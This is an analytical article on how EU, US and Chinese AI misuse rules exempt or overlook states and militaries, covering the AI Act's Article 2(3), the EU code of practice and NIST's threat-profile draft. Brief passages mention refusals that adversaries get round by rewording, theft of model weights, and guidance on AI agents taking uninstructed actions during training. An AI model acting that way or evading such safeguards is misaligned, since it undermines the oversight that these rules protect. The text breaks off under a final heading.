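# Exclusion of states and militaries from AI rules on weapons misuse

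## Background: what the rules against AI weapons misuse are, and how a state can fall outside them

Rules against AI weapons misuse are laws, codes of practice and guidelines in which governments ask AI developers to keep their models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or mount serious cyberattacks. The European Union, the United States and China have all issued such rules. A misuse provision is a passage in which a government asks developers to prevent deliberate harmful use of their models.

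The same governments run armies, cyber commands and intelligence services, which use AI in their own work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy paper that calls for stricter oversight of AI companies, describes a Pentagon effort in 2025 to bring commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence operations. Sometimes an intelligence agency also helps write guidance for AI companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, co-wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for AI companies, with NIST and CISA.

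A government that asks a company to refuse requests for malicious code may itself employ people who write such code. Whether a misuse provision covers those employees, or their counterparts in a rival country, depends on its wording.

### Misuse and safeguards

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines misuse as the deliberate use of a model to harm public safety or national security, so it does not cover accidents. The institute counts only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. It also treats an attack as a series of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. For example, someone with a written procedure for making a toxin still needs the ingredients, the equipment and a way to release it. The institute acknowledges that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything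 a developer does.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI companies, describes the same dangers by their effects. It lists CBRN and "cyber offence" among the risks that every signatory must assess. A model creates CBRN risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors, or significantly increases their potential impact, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure. A model might contribute by automatically finding software flaws or by writing code to exploit them.

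Lower barriers matter most to people who lack training, such as a small terrorist cell, but greater impact can matter just as much to an organisation that already has chemists, laboratories and professional hackers. States have more of these than anyone else, so a definition that includes both lower barriers and greater impact can cover states even if it was written mainly with amateurs in mind.

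A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI governance, covers five practices:

- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- further training after that, for example to make the model refuse certain requests
- monitoring how people use the model
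- controlling who has access to it
- evaluating the model before release, so that the developer can decide on what terms to release it

The Commission's chapter also covers the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who copies them can run the model without monitoring and try to train away its refusals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes unauthorised access, where an intruder breaks into the developer's systems, from unauthorised use, where a customer with a legitimate account tricks the model or breaks the terms of service, and an intelligence service could attempt either.

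Most of these measures apply regardless of who the user is. A public chatbot should refuse to tell a government chemist how to make a nerve agent, just as it should refuse a member of a sect, and material that a developer has filtered out of the training data is missing for everyone. Access control does depend on identity, since a developer can reserve a less restricted version of a model for customers it has vetted, which could include a defence ministry. So a provision written with terrorists in mind may still hinder a state that relies on the public version, though perhaps not by much. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and notes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply after an adversary rewords them.

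### Models and systems

An AI model is the trained core of a product, and an AI system is the product itself, or at least something a person can operate. According to the EU AI Act, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own"; they need further components, such as a user interface. A public chatbot, a hospital's note-taking program and an intelligence agency's tool for sorting intercepted messages could be three systems built on one model.

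The distinction between models and systems affects what an exclusion can cover. A duty on the model applies early in the supply chain, often before the developer knows who all the customers will be. Because a duty on the system applies to a particular product with a particular use, a legislature can easily exempt military products without exempting others. The Commission's chapter addresses providers of models, while the military exclusion in the EU AI Act's *Article 2 Scope* refers to systems.

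### The European, American and Chinese texts

The EU AI Act is a binding regulation, in force since 1 August 2024 according to the European Commission, the EU's executive. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter duties where a model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The law presumes such risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission), it can demand information, require a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model taken off the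 market. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents and cyber offence among the risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to meet the Act's duties, and most of the relevant companies have signed it.

In the United States, the main text on misuse is a voluntary draft guideline from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft in January 2025 and invited comments until 15 March (NIST, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, 2025). The guideline covers dual-use foundation models, which are broadly capable models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks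 posing a serious risk to security. The term comes from a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. One example in the order is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain CBRN weapons. NIST's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

China's counterpart is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the first version on 9 September 2024 (*AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024) and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Version 2.0 has a new scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, according to a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards (*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment report in *How China Views AI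 Risks and What to do About Them* that the country's internet regulator guided the project and that version 2.0 has considerably more on CBRN weapons than version 1.0. The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. They note that TC260 began recruiting participants to draft a formal standard on grading AI risks ten days after version 2.0's release.

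Of these texts, only the European one is legally binding. When EU legislators exempt a military system, they remove an obligation that would otherwise carry penalties. An exception in a voluntary guideline removes no legal obligation, since developers were already free to ignore the guideline. It is useful mainly as evidence of whom the drafters had in mind.

### State, non-state and state-sponsored actors

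A state actor is a government body, including the armed forces and intelligence services, or a person acting under its lawful authority. A non-state actor is a person or group not acting under the lawful authority of any state. A government employee can be either, depending on whether they are acting under that authority. For example, an army officer who breaks into a foreign bank on orders from a cyber command is a state actor, but the same officer doing so for private gain is a non-state actor.

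Non-state actors can also be capable attackers. For planning the security of model weights, the Commission's chapter defines "non-state external threats" as non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and already have major infrastructure for attacks. Under the chapter, companies are asked to plan for such groups, for insiders and for any "other expected threat actors", a phrase broad enough to include a foreign intelligence service.

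State-sponsored actors are nominally private groups that a state directs, pays or tolerates, such as a hacking contractor with a ministry among its clients. They fit badly into rules that divide actors into state and non-state. A contractor working to written orders closely resembles a government department, while a gang that the state tolerates may differ from other gangs mainly in that the police leave it alone as long as its victims live abroad. A developer looking at a suspicious account can rarely tell which kind of group is using it.

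### The positions a state can hold

As a regulator, a state can write misuse provisions and ask developers to follow them. It can also use AI for its own weapons, either by commissioning systems from its own industry or by buying access to a commercial model. And it can misuse another country's model as a hostile actor, for example by having its hackers open accounts with a foreign AI company under false names.

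A government can hold all of these positions at once. Which description fits may also depend on who gives it. Suppose country A's intelligence service uses a model made in country B to plan an attack on B's electricity grid. Officials in A would call this use of AI for national security, while officials in B would call it misuse and expect the developer to stop it. Both could be defining misuse as "use that harms national security", each with their own nation in mind.

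A state that uses AI for its own weapons is not necessarily breaking any rule. Using a model to improve a ship's navigation raises different legal questions from using it to develop a biological weapon, and the answers come mostly from international law rather than AI rules.

### Three forms of exclusion

An exemption by purpose excludes AI from a law because of what it is used for. If a law exempted "AI used for defence", a private company's missile-guidance program would fall outside it. AI used by the army's payroll department might well still be covered, because paying salaries is not really defence. The closest real example is the EU AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

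An own-government carve-out exempts a government's own systems or activities from rules that bind others. A hypothetical example is a guideline for all AI developers "except for systems operated by agencies of this government". This exemption depends on who owns or controls a system, whatever its purpose, so it would cover the tax office as well as the army but no foreign government. Actual carve-outs tend to be narrower. The executive order behind the NIST draft, for instance, exempted AI used as a component of a national security system, the US legal category for government information systems that serve intelligence, military or related work.

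The remaining form is easier to overlook because it contains no words like "except" or "does not apply". It lies in the threat description, the part of a text that identifies whose misuse developers should prevent. For example, a code of conduct might read "Developers shall prevent terrorists and criminal gangs from obtaining help with nerve agents." This code exempts nobody, but a developer that helped a foreign army's laboratory make a nerve agent would not have broken it, because an army is neither a terrorist group nor a gang. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, quotes a passage from China's framework that comes close to this pattern. The passage describes those who might exploit AI to acquire weapons knowledge as "extremists or terrorists".

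A legislature that exempts its army from a rule has decided that the rule should not apply there. If a rule mentions only terrorists, we cannot tell from the wording alone whether its drafters decided to leave states out, picked the most vivid example, or assumed that treaties and defence ministries would deal with the rest.

A law can contain any one of these forms of exclusion without the others. For example, one article could exempt the country's own army from every requirement, while another requires developers to stop foreign spies from using their models to attack power stations. A government worried about foreign attack has an obvious motive to enact both. Conversely, a law could bind the army like everyone else but name only terrorists as misusers. The army would then have to test and document its systems, but developers would have no duty to guard against foreign spies. An exemption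 by purpose also does not entail an exemption for the country's own government, as the examples of the missile company and the tax office show.

The NIST draft grew out of an order with an exception for national security systems, but it also names a nation state, alongside a criminal organisation, as a possible misuser. A military exemption therefore does not imply that states are considered harmless.

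### The claim of shared concern

Much discussion of AI diplomacy rests on the claim that the United States, China and the EU share a concern about misuse. On this view, they compete over AI, but none of them wants a terrorist group to use a model to make a pathogen, or a criminal gang to use one to shut down a power grid. Each has asked developers to guard against such uses, so they should be able to cooperate on misuse even while they disagree about most other subjects. In China, TC260 presented the original version of its framework as a way to promote consensus among governments on AI safety. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now regard a major terrorist attack carried out with AI as a credible concern. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Non-state actors'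 misuse of AI and its effects on international security"), Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) warn of misuse by terrorist organisations and transnational criminal groups. Their institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing had discussed the problem with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in Munich in February 2026, and one chapter of the report examines whether China and the United States can curb it.

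## The EU military exemption: what it removes from the AI Act and what it leaves in

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts qualifying military AI systems from the whole regulation, including the bans in Article 5 and the requirements for high-risk systems, without requiring substitute safeguards. By contrast, Article 2(4) exempts foreign authorities that use AI systems in police or judicial cooperation with the EU only if they adequately protect fundamental rights.

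The exemption covers AI systems, but the duties concerning CBRN weapons and cyberattacks fall on providers of AI models. It therefore removes less of the EU's rules on weapons misuse than it first appears to, though how much less is partly unsettled.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

The first sentence of Article 2(3) excludes areas outside the scope of Union law from the Act. This limit would exist even if it were unwritten, because the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so. The same sentence also protects the member states' competences in national security, which nothing in the Act may affect, whether or not it concerns AI systems. Only EU member states benefit from this protection, which extends to any entity they have entrusted with security tasks, such as a private company that runs a surveillance programme for a national intelligence service.

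The exemption that people usually have in mind covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies "with or without modification", so an army can use an ordinary product unmodified and still be exempt. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so an arms manufacturer benefits as much as a ministry. It sets no condition about nationality, so on this wording a system that the US Army uses at a base in Germany is as exempt as one that the German army uses. Because of the words "in so far", the same product can be exempt in one use and covered by the Act in another.

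The last part of Article 2(3) deals with output from abroad. The Act normally binds companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it. A firm in Virginia that analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends the results to a European defence ministry would therefore ordinarily have to comply. Article 2(3) exempts the firm if the output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

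### Systems with more than one purpose

Few products have a single purpose for their whole life. Legislators dealt with mixed and changing purposes in Recital 24. Recitals explain a law and help courts to interpret it, but they have no binding force of their own. Applied to some simple examples, Recital 24 gives these results:

| Example | Result |
|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to armed forces | The Act does not apply |
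| A company sells one image-analysis system to an army and to the police | The Act applies and the company must comply, but the army may still use the system for defence |
| An intelligence service lends its face-recognition system to the police for a month | The Act applies, and the police must make sure that the system complies |
| An army uses an office assistant sold to the general public | The Act does not apply to the army's use |

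The exemption does not cover law enforcement or public security. When the police take over a military system, they become responsible for making it comply with the Act, which may be difficult. The original developer had no legal reason to keep the records the Act requires, and the police can hardly reconstruct them afterwards.

In the office assistant example, the army has no duties under the Act for its military use of the product, but the company that sold the assistant to the public keeps all of its duties. Likewise, a hostile foreign intelligence service that misuses a European chatbot may well be exempt, since it is pursuing its own national security. The developer would still have to manage the risk of such use, because that duty comes with putting a powerful model on the market and does not depend on the legal position of the person misusing it.

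### Where the wording came from, and the dispute about it

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the exemption covered only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The member states later had national security added. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, traces the present wording to an almost identical clause that member states put forward in 2021, in negotiations over a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. They got the wording into the AI Act in the last stage of the talks between the European Parliament, the member state governments and the Commission, which ended in December 2023.

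According to Vogiatzoglou, the governments were responding to the EU's Court of Justice, which has long read security exceptions narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. Once a government imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies and the Court can review the government's actions. The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity", however, exempts private companies as well as ministries. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law ranks as primary law, like the EU treaties, and so overrides the Act. If that is right, a future judgment could limit the exemption to what governments do entirely by themselves.

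The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 24. National security is the sole responsibility of the member states under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and security work has specific operational needs and national rules. For military and defence uses, the legislators regarded public international law as "the more appropriate legal framework", an assumption that needs separate examination.

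Another reply to Vogiatzoglou is that *La Quadrature du Net* concerned governments that wanted to escape EU rules already binding on private companies. With the AI Act, the EU legislature itself decided where new rules should stop, and a judgment about the reach of existing rules does not oblige it to regulate military AI. This seems a good answer for weapons systems. It is less convincing for surveillance by private contractors, where the Court has already rejected the idea that a security purpose is enough to put a company beyond EU law, but only a court case can settle the matter.

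Vogiatzoglou also criticises the border between national security, which is exempt, and public security, which is not. The Court defines national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. EU legislators described public security in very similar terms in a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, referring to the survival of the population and to military interests. The Court still distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent.

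A company cannot apply that test when it sells a product. For example, a program might search records of chemical purchases for signs of a planned nerve agent attack. Preventing terrorism is part of national security under the Court's definition, but investigating a planned crime is also ordinary police work, and police and security agencies increasingly work together. In practice, the program's legal status might depend on which agency signed the contract.

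Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Center for Democracy and Technology, fear that governments will exploit this uncertainty by invoking national security for purposes such as border control. *Cop out*, a report by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, describes police and border agencies as already eager for the powers AI offers, and the EU as building the infrastructure for them out of public view. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent for governments stretching the concept of national security.

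Yet Vogiatzoglou doubts that the exemption will have much practical effect. Security agencies often lack the money and expertise to develop AI without industry, and a supplier that wants to sell to both the police and an intelligence service would need two versions, only one of which must comply with the Act. Data protection law, and with it the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, also continues to apply whenever private companies originally collected the personal data. These constraints limit surveillance but do little about weapons, because a system that designs toxins or writes malicious code may not process any personal data.

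### Why models are different

The duties in the AI Act that matter most for weapons misuse are in Articles 51 to 55, which cover general-purpose AI models. Article 51 sets out when a model counts as carrying systemic risk, and Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess and mitigate that risk. Recital 110 includes CBRN weapons and offensive cyber capabilities among the possible risks. The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

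The military exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems". Later in the same article, the exemptions for scientific research and for testing and development before a product reaches the market cover "AI systems or AI models". A lawyer would normally infer that the legislators left models out of the military exemption on purpose. The European Commission's FAQ page *Scope and objectives* also uses "system or model" for the research exemption and "AI systems" for the military one.

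The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The April 2021 proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models, so its military exemption referred to systems. Legislators may have failed to revisit that word when they added the rules on models, but they did add models to the research exemption, which makes an oversight less likely. A government that wanted to keep a military model outside the Act would probably rely instead on the start of Article 2(3), which protects national security competences and is not limited to systems.

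#### A commercial model that a defence ministry also buys

Suppose a company offers a model with systemic risk to businesses throughout the EU and also sells access to a defence ministry. Because the company has placed the model on the market, it must assess and mitigate the risk that someone will use it to build CBRN weapons or mount serious cyberattacks. The sale to the ministry would not remove this duty even if a court read "AI systems" in Article 2(3) to include models, because the model does not serve exclusively military purposes. If the ministry builds a program on top of the model and uses it only to choose targets, that program is a system and falls outside the Act. These answers are as settled as they can be without a court judgment.

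The case is harder if the ministry wants a special version without the usual refusals. The European Commission's code of practice treats differently tuned versions as versions of the same model. Companies that sign the code agree to describe in their reports any version that they put on the market or that anyone uses, including differences in safeguards. On its face, this includes the ministry's version. The code does not forbid such a sale, and it lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safeguard.

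But it is unclear whether the Commission could demand details of the ministry's version or object to it. The company and the ministry would presumably argue that this affects a member state's competence for national security. The Commission could reply that it is supervising a commercial product, not the army's use of it. Both arguments have support in the text. A national regulator could not resolve the conflict, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models.

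#### A model built only for a ministry

If a ministry, military or civilian, trains a model on its own computers and never supplies it to anyone else, it does not place the model on the market, so the duties of providers do not apply. The model therefore falls outside Article 55 however dangerous it is, even without the military exemption. This is the largest gap in the EU's rules for a government that wants AI for weapons work.

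The position is less clear if a contractor trains the model and delivers it. Article 3 of the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. Delivery to a single customer under contract could meet that definition. The contractor would then have placed a general-purpose model on the market, and the military exemption, read literally, would not help because it covers only systems. That would be odd, since the contractor could escape this result by adding a user interface and delivering a finished system. A court might avoid it by relying on the protection of national security competences, or by holding that a model made to order for one ministry never reaches a market.

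If the contractor later offers the model to civilian customers, it clearly places the model on the market and the duties apply from then on.

#### What changed in 2026

The EU revised the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The compromise text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes several changes to Article 2, which concern the processing of personal data and products already subject to other safety laws. It leaves the wording of Article 2(3) unchanged, so the difference between systems and models remains.

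The revision postpones the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of certain regulated products. Civilian developers do not have to meet these requirements yet either, so for now the exemption spares military developers relatively little. The duties on general-purpose models already apply.

The Commission's page of answers describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. This does not help with the difficult cases because it is narrower than Article 2(3), which can exempt an army's use of a civilian product regardless of the designer's intent. Where the two differ, the regulation prevails.

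### Whose misuse the code of practice covers

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act "relatively vague" about how providers should meet their obligations. The safety and security chapter of the code of practice provides more detail. Legislators noted in the 2026 revision that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. Still, the chapter is the best evidence of whom the EU expects developers to guard against.

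The European Commission's entries on CBRN weapons and cyber offence refer to "malicious actors", which the chapter's glossary does not define. Neither entry is limited to terrorists or criminals. Both cover greater impact as well as lower barriers, so they can apply to a state's weapons laboratory or cyber command.

The chapter also has provisions that could bring states into a developer's assessment. Companies have to write scenarios of how a risk might come about, and when they test a model, they have to be as skilled at getting the most out of it as the "misuse actors" in those scenarios. If a scenario features a state laboratory, the test has to assume that laboratory's level of skill. The chapter also lists the capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk. But it doesn't expressly require any scenario to include a government, so a company that considers only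 a lone extremist can run a much easier test.

#### Protection against theft

The code is more explicit about who might steal a model. Under Measure 6.1, a company sets a "security goal" that identifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include "non-state external threats", insiders and "other expected threat actors", because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a provision requires. A company must therefore plan for a foreign intelligence service only if the company itself expects that service to try to steal its model.

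States also come under the measure less obviously, through insiders. The glossary's definition of insiders includes people who have infiltrated a company as part of an industrial espionage operation, whether a competitor or a government sent them.

Earlier drafts were more specific about the level of protection. They used a scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, on which higher levels mean protection against more capable attackers. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have committed companies to level 3 against well-resourced non-state actors and insiders. If companies expected a state to attempt a theft, the draft only encouraged them to work towards level 4 or above.

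The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went further. It made level 3 the minimum and would also have committed companies to achieving higher goals, such as levels 4 and 5, on terms set out in separate measures. The text still named only "non-state-level adversaries" as the attackers to be stopped. But the previous draft had placed protection against states at level 4, so this version came closest to requiring it.

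The final code drops the fixed levels and keeps RAND's report on securing model weights only as an example of guidance that a company may compare its security against when it reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The final wording is stronger than the second draft in one respect, because it requires a company that expects a state attack to plan for it, which the second draft only encouraged. It is weaker than the third draft in that no outside standard determines how good the protection must be.

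It is not clear why the drafters made this change. When the experts who chaired the work presented the final chapter, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not connect either to the security goal. One plausible explanation is that few companies, if any, could promise to withstand a determined attack by a leading intelligence service. Another is that the drafters preferred not to tie a European code to a private American organisation's scale. Under either explanation, the drafters could still have considered states a threat.

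The commitment on theft also does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and it ends when a company releases a model's weights. In both cases, a foreign army can download a model at least as capable instead of stealing one.

#### What national security law can hide from the regulator

Under Measure 7.7, companies should give the AI Office their full reports explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, except where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require redactions. This exception limits what companies disclose, but doesn't change their duty to assess and reduce the risks.

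These laws can be those of a country outside the EU. Suppose an American developer and a US government laboratory test the developer's model for knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the results are classified. American law may forbid the company to show them to officials in Brussels. The company could then redact them from its report and still comply with the code. The AI Office would have to judge the nuclear risk of a model on sale in Europe without the results of the most informative test. The same could happen with the special version for a defence ministry, if national law makes the contract secret.

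The exception covers only redactions that such laws require, so a company may not black out a passage just because a ministry prefers it. But Measure 7.7 contains no procedure for the AI Office to check whether a redaction is necessary.

The exception in Measure 7.7 does not cover general safety frameworks or serious incident reports. Companies must give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework, the document that sets out how they manage risk across all their models. When they report a serious incident, such as a major cyberattack to which their model contributed, they may redact only what other EU law obliges them to withhold. If the US government ordered an American company to keep silent about how its model had helped foreign hackers, the company could not rely on Measure 7.7 to leave the details out of its incident report.

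## US national-security carve-outs: foreign states as threats, the government's own use as an exception

The American exceptions cover only the US government's own work. They are narrower than the EU's military exemption, which applies to any country's armed forces. American guidance also treats foreign governments, as well as terrorists and criminals, as possible misusers of AI.

### The exception in Executive Order 14110

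The American guidelines on misuse go back to Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.1(a)(ii), Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to help developers red-team their models, which means attacking them in tests to find weaknesses. The instruction adds in brackets "except for AI used as a component of a national security system".

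A federal statute, 44 U.S.C. 3552, defines a national security system. It must be an information system that a US agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organisation uses or operates on the agency's behalf. It must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- it involves intelligence activities
- it involves code-making or code-breaking for national security
- it involves the command and control of military forces
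- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon
- it is critical to carrying out military or intelligence missions directly, which rules out routine administration such as payroll
- it handles information that the government has classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy

Only the US government can have a national security system in this sense, so the French army's targeting software is not one.

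The exception also depends on where the AI is installed. If a company offers a model to the public and the NSA builds the same model into a program for sorting intercepted messages, the exception covers only the NSA's program. The guidelines still apply to the public version, and the company is supposed to consider that foreign spies might misuse it.

Biden's order also instructed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

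President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed a replacement, whose text appears in the U.S. Code. It directed his advisers to write an AI action plan and to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, but it contained no new instruction on weapons misuse. The action plan that followed assigned NIST's AI centre to work with leading American developers, according to NIST.

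### Threat profiles in NIST AI 800-1

NIST published the second draft of its misuse guideline, NIST AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden's order was revoked. The draft mentions the exception for national security systems only in a footnote that quotes the order, and its section on scope does not exclude military uses.

Under Practice 1.2 of the draft, a developer draws up "threat profiles" before training a model, describing how malicious actors might use it to cause harm. The developer first estimates what the model will be able to do, mainly by looking at similar models already in use. Each profile covers the actor, the chain of tasks needed to cause the harm, the help the model could give with each task, and the harm itself. The developer checks the profiles against real data, case studies or expert opinion to find gaps, plans how to add new profiles later, and records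 why it considers the list adequate.

In a note to this practice, the institute points out that a single capability may require several profiles. Its example is the automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways. For an attack on an electricity company, the two profiles could look like this:

| Part of the profile | Criminal organisation | Nation state |
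|---|---|---|
| Actor | A ransomware gang with few skilled members | A military cyber unit with its own experts |
| Chain of tasks | Exploit a known flaw, encrypt the company's files, demand payment | Find an unknown flaw, stay hidden for months, cut the power during a crisis |
| Main help from the model | Coaching people through steps they could not manage alone | Searching far more software than the unit's staff could |
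| Harm | A ransom and several days of lost business | A blackout in wartime |

The choice of profiles affects the developer's later work. Under Practice 1.3, the developer estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be, given the tools the actor already has. Under Practice 4.2, it compares its red team's expertise, resources and time with the relevant attacker's. If the red team is weaker, the developer should make the team's job easier, for example by splitting a complex task into parts or giving the team more access to the model. Profiling a state therefore makes the test much harder, as it does under the EU's code.

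Profiles also affect protection against theft. Under Objective 3, a developer considers how sophisticated a potential thief is and how badly they want the model. If preventing misuse depends on keeping a model secret, the institute recommends developing it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and adjusting or halting development if that risk rises.

None of this obliges a developer to write a profile of a state. The note recommends only that developers consider that one capability may have several profiles. The note is still more explicit about states than the EU's code of practice.

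### Chemical, biological and cyber attackers

In Appendix D of the draft, which covers chemical and biological misuse, the institute distinguishes state actors, who often have teams of scientists, extensive resources and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, who usually lack some of these. All three of its sample profiles describe non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise.

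At least two points in the appendix could plausibly explain the omission. The institute suggests that developers focus in particular on how a model could lower barriers for less sophisticated actors. It also expects government agencies to give companies suitable threat profiles, because agencies have sensitive information about attackers that companies lack. The government would probably rather share a detailed profile of a foreign weapons programme privately than publish it in a guideline.

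The institute's focus on marginal risk also tends to give states less weight. It observes that some actors are already likely to succeed by certain routes, such as making a known pathogen in a professional laboratory, so a model makes less difference to them. Many state laboratories fit that description. A developer could therefore list a state as a threat, follow the method correctly and conclude that the model makes little difference to that state.

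That conclusion would not hold for every weapon, and ignoring states becomes riskier as models become more capable. The scenarios in Appendix D include designing a new or enhanced agent, where even experienced scientists might benefit from a model. The institute considers detailed profiles necessary mainly when a model may advance the frontier of what malicious actors can do. It also suggests assessing whether an actor could steal a model's weights or train the model further on private data. A state with its own weapons data is better placed to do such training than a small terrorist cell.

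Appendix E, on cyber misuse, gives states more prominence. The institute begins with security professionals' common distinction between "nation state-associated hackers" and criminals who want money. It further divides these groups by skill and aim, which separates a unit gathering intelligence from one preparing sabotage. The word "associated" is broad enough to include contractors who hack for a government. Other possible misusers include politically motivated "hacktivists" and businesses that sell zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

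The institute describes three ways in which a model could increase cyberattacks. Automation lets an attacker carry out more of them with the same staff, attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and accessibility allows more people to take part. It illustrates automation with a simple calculation. Suppose that a certain kind of attack now causes harm *B* per year, and that a model automates a task which takes up 20% of the time for each attack. An attack then takes 0.8 of its former time, so an attacker can attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The expected harm rises to 1.25*B*, and the risk attributable to the model is the difference:

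1.25*B* − *B* = 0.25*B*

The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be so regular. The increase would be smaller if each additional target were harder to break into than the last, and larger if cheaper attacks attracted new attackers.

This calculation treats states differently from the method in Appendix D, where a state's existing expertise in biology is a reason to attribute less risk to the model. In the cyber example, the percentage applies to existing activity, so a country with a large espionage programme has a large *B* and even a modest improvement matters. A well-funded cyber unit may already have automated the task, in which case the model would save it less than 20% of its time. Still, a developer that applies both appendices has more reason to worry about states as hackers than as makers of known pathogens.

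Both appendices count harm to US national security as a cost, but neither has an entry for harm the United States might do to others. The institute's list of everyone with a role in managing misuse includes government agencies, which are expected to study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law and share information. The draft thus presents US agencies as a source of help to developers and foreign agencies as possible attackers.

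Neither appendix covers nuclear or radiological weapons, though the main text includes them among the dangers. Biden had directed the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, to test models for nuclear risks.

### The status of the draft

NIST appears never to have finished the guideline. A list of current drafts from NIST (2026), updated on 2 March, still includes the second draft of AI 800-1, but this is weak evidence by itself because the list also includes the first draft, which the second replaced. On its news page, which runs to at least April 2026, NIST's AI centre has announced two later documents in the series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-1. The simplest explanation is that work stopped after the change of president, although nobody seems to have withdrawn the draft.

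The incident guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 lists ten practices for cases in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions during training or testing. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a foreign spy told a model to attack a power station, the attack would not count as a control incident, because an adversary directed it.

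The agencies call their subject "super intelligence" because the official term changed. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump ordered the government in September 2026 to use that term instead of AI, and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

### Separate rules for the government's own systems

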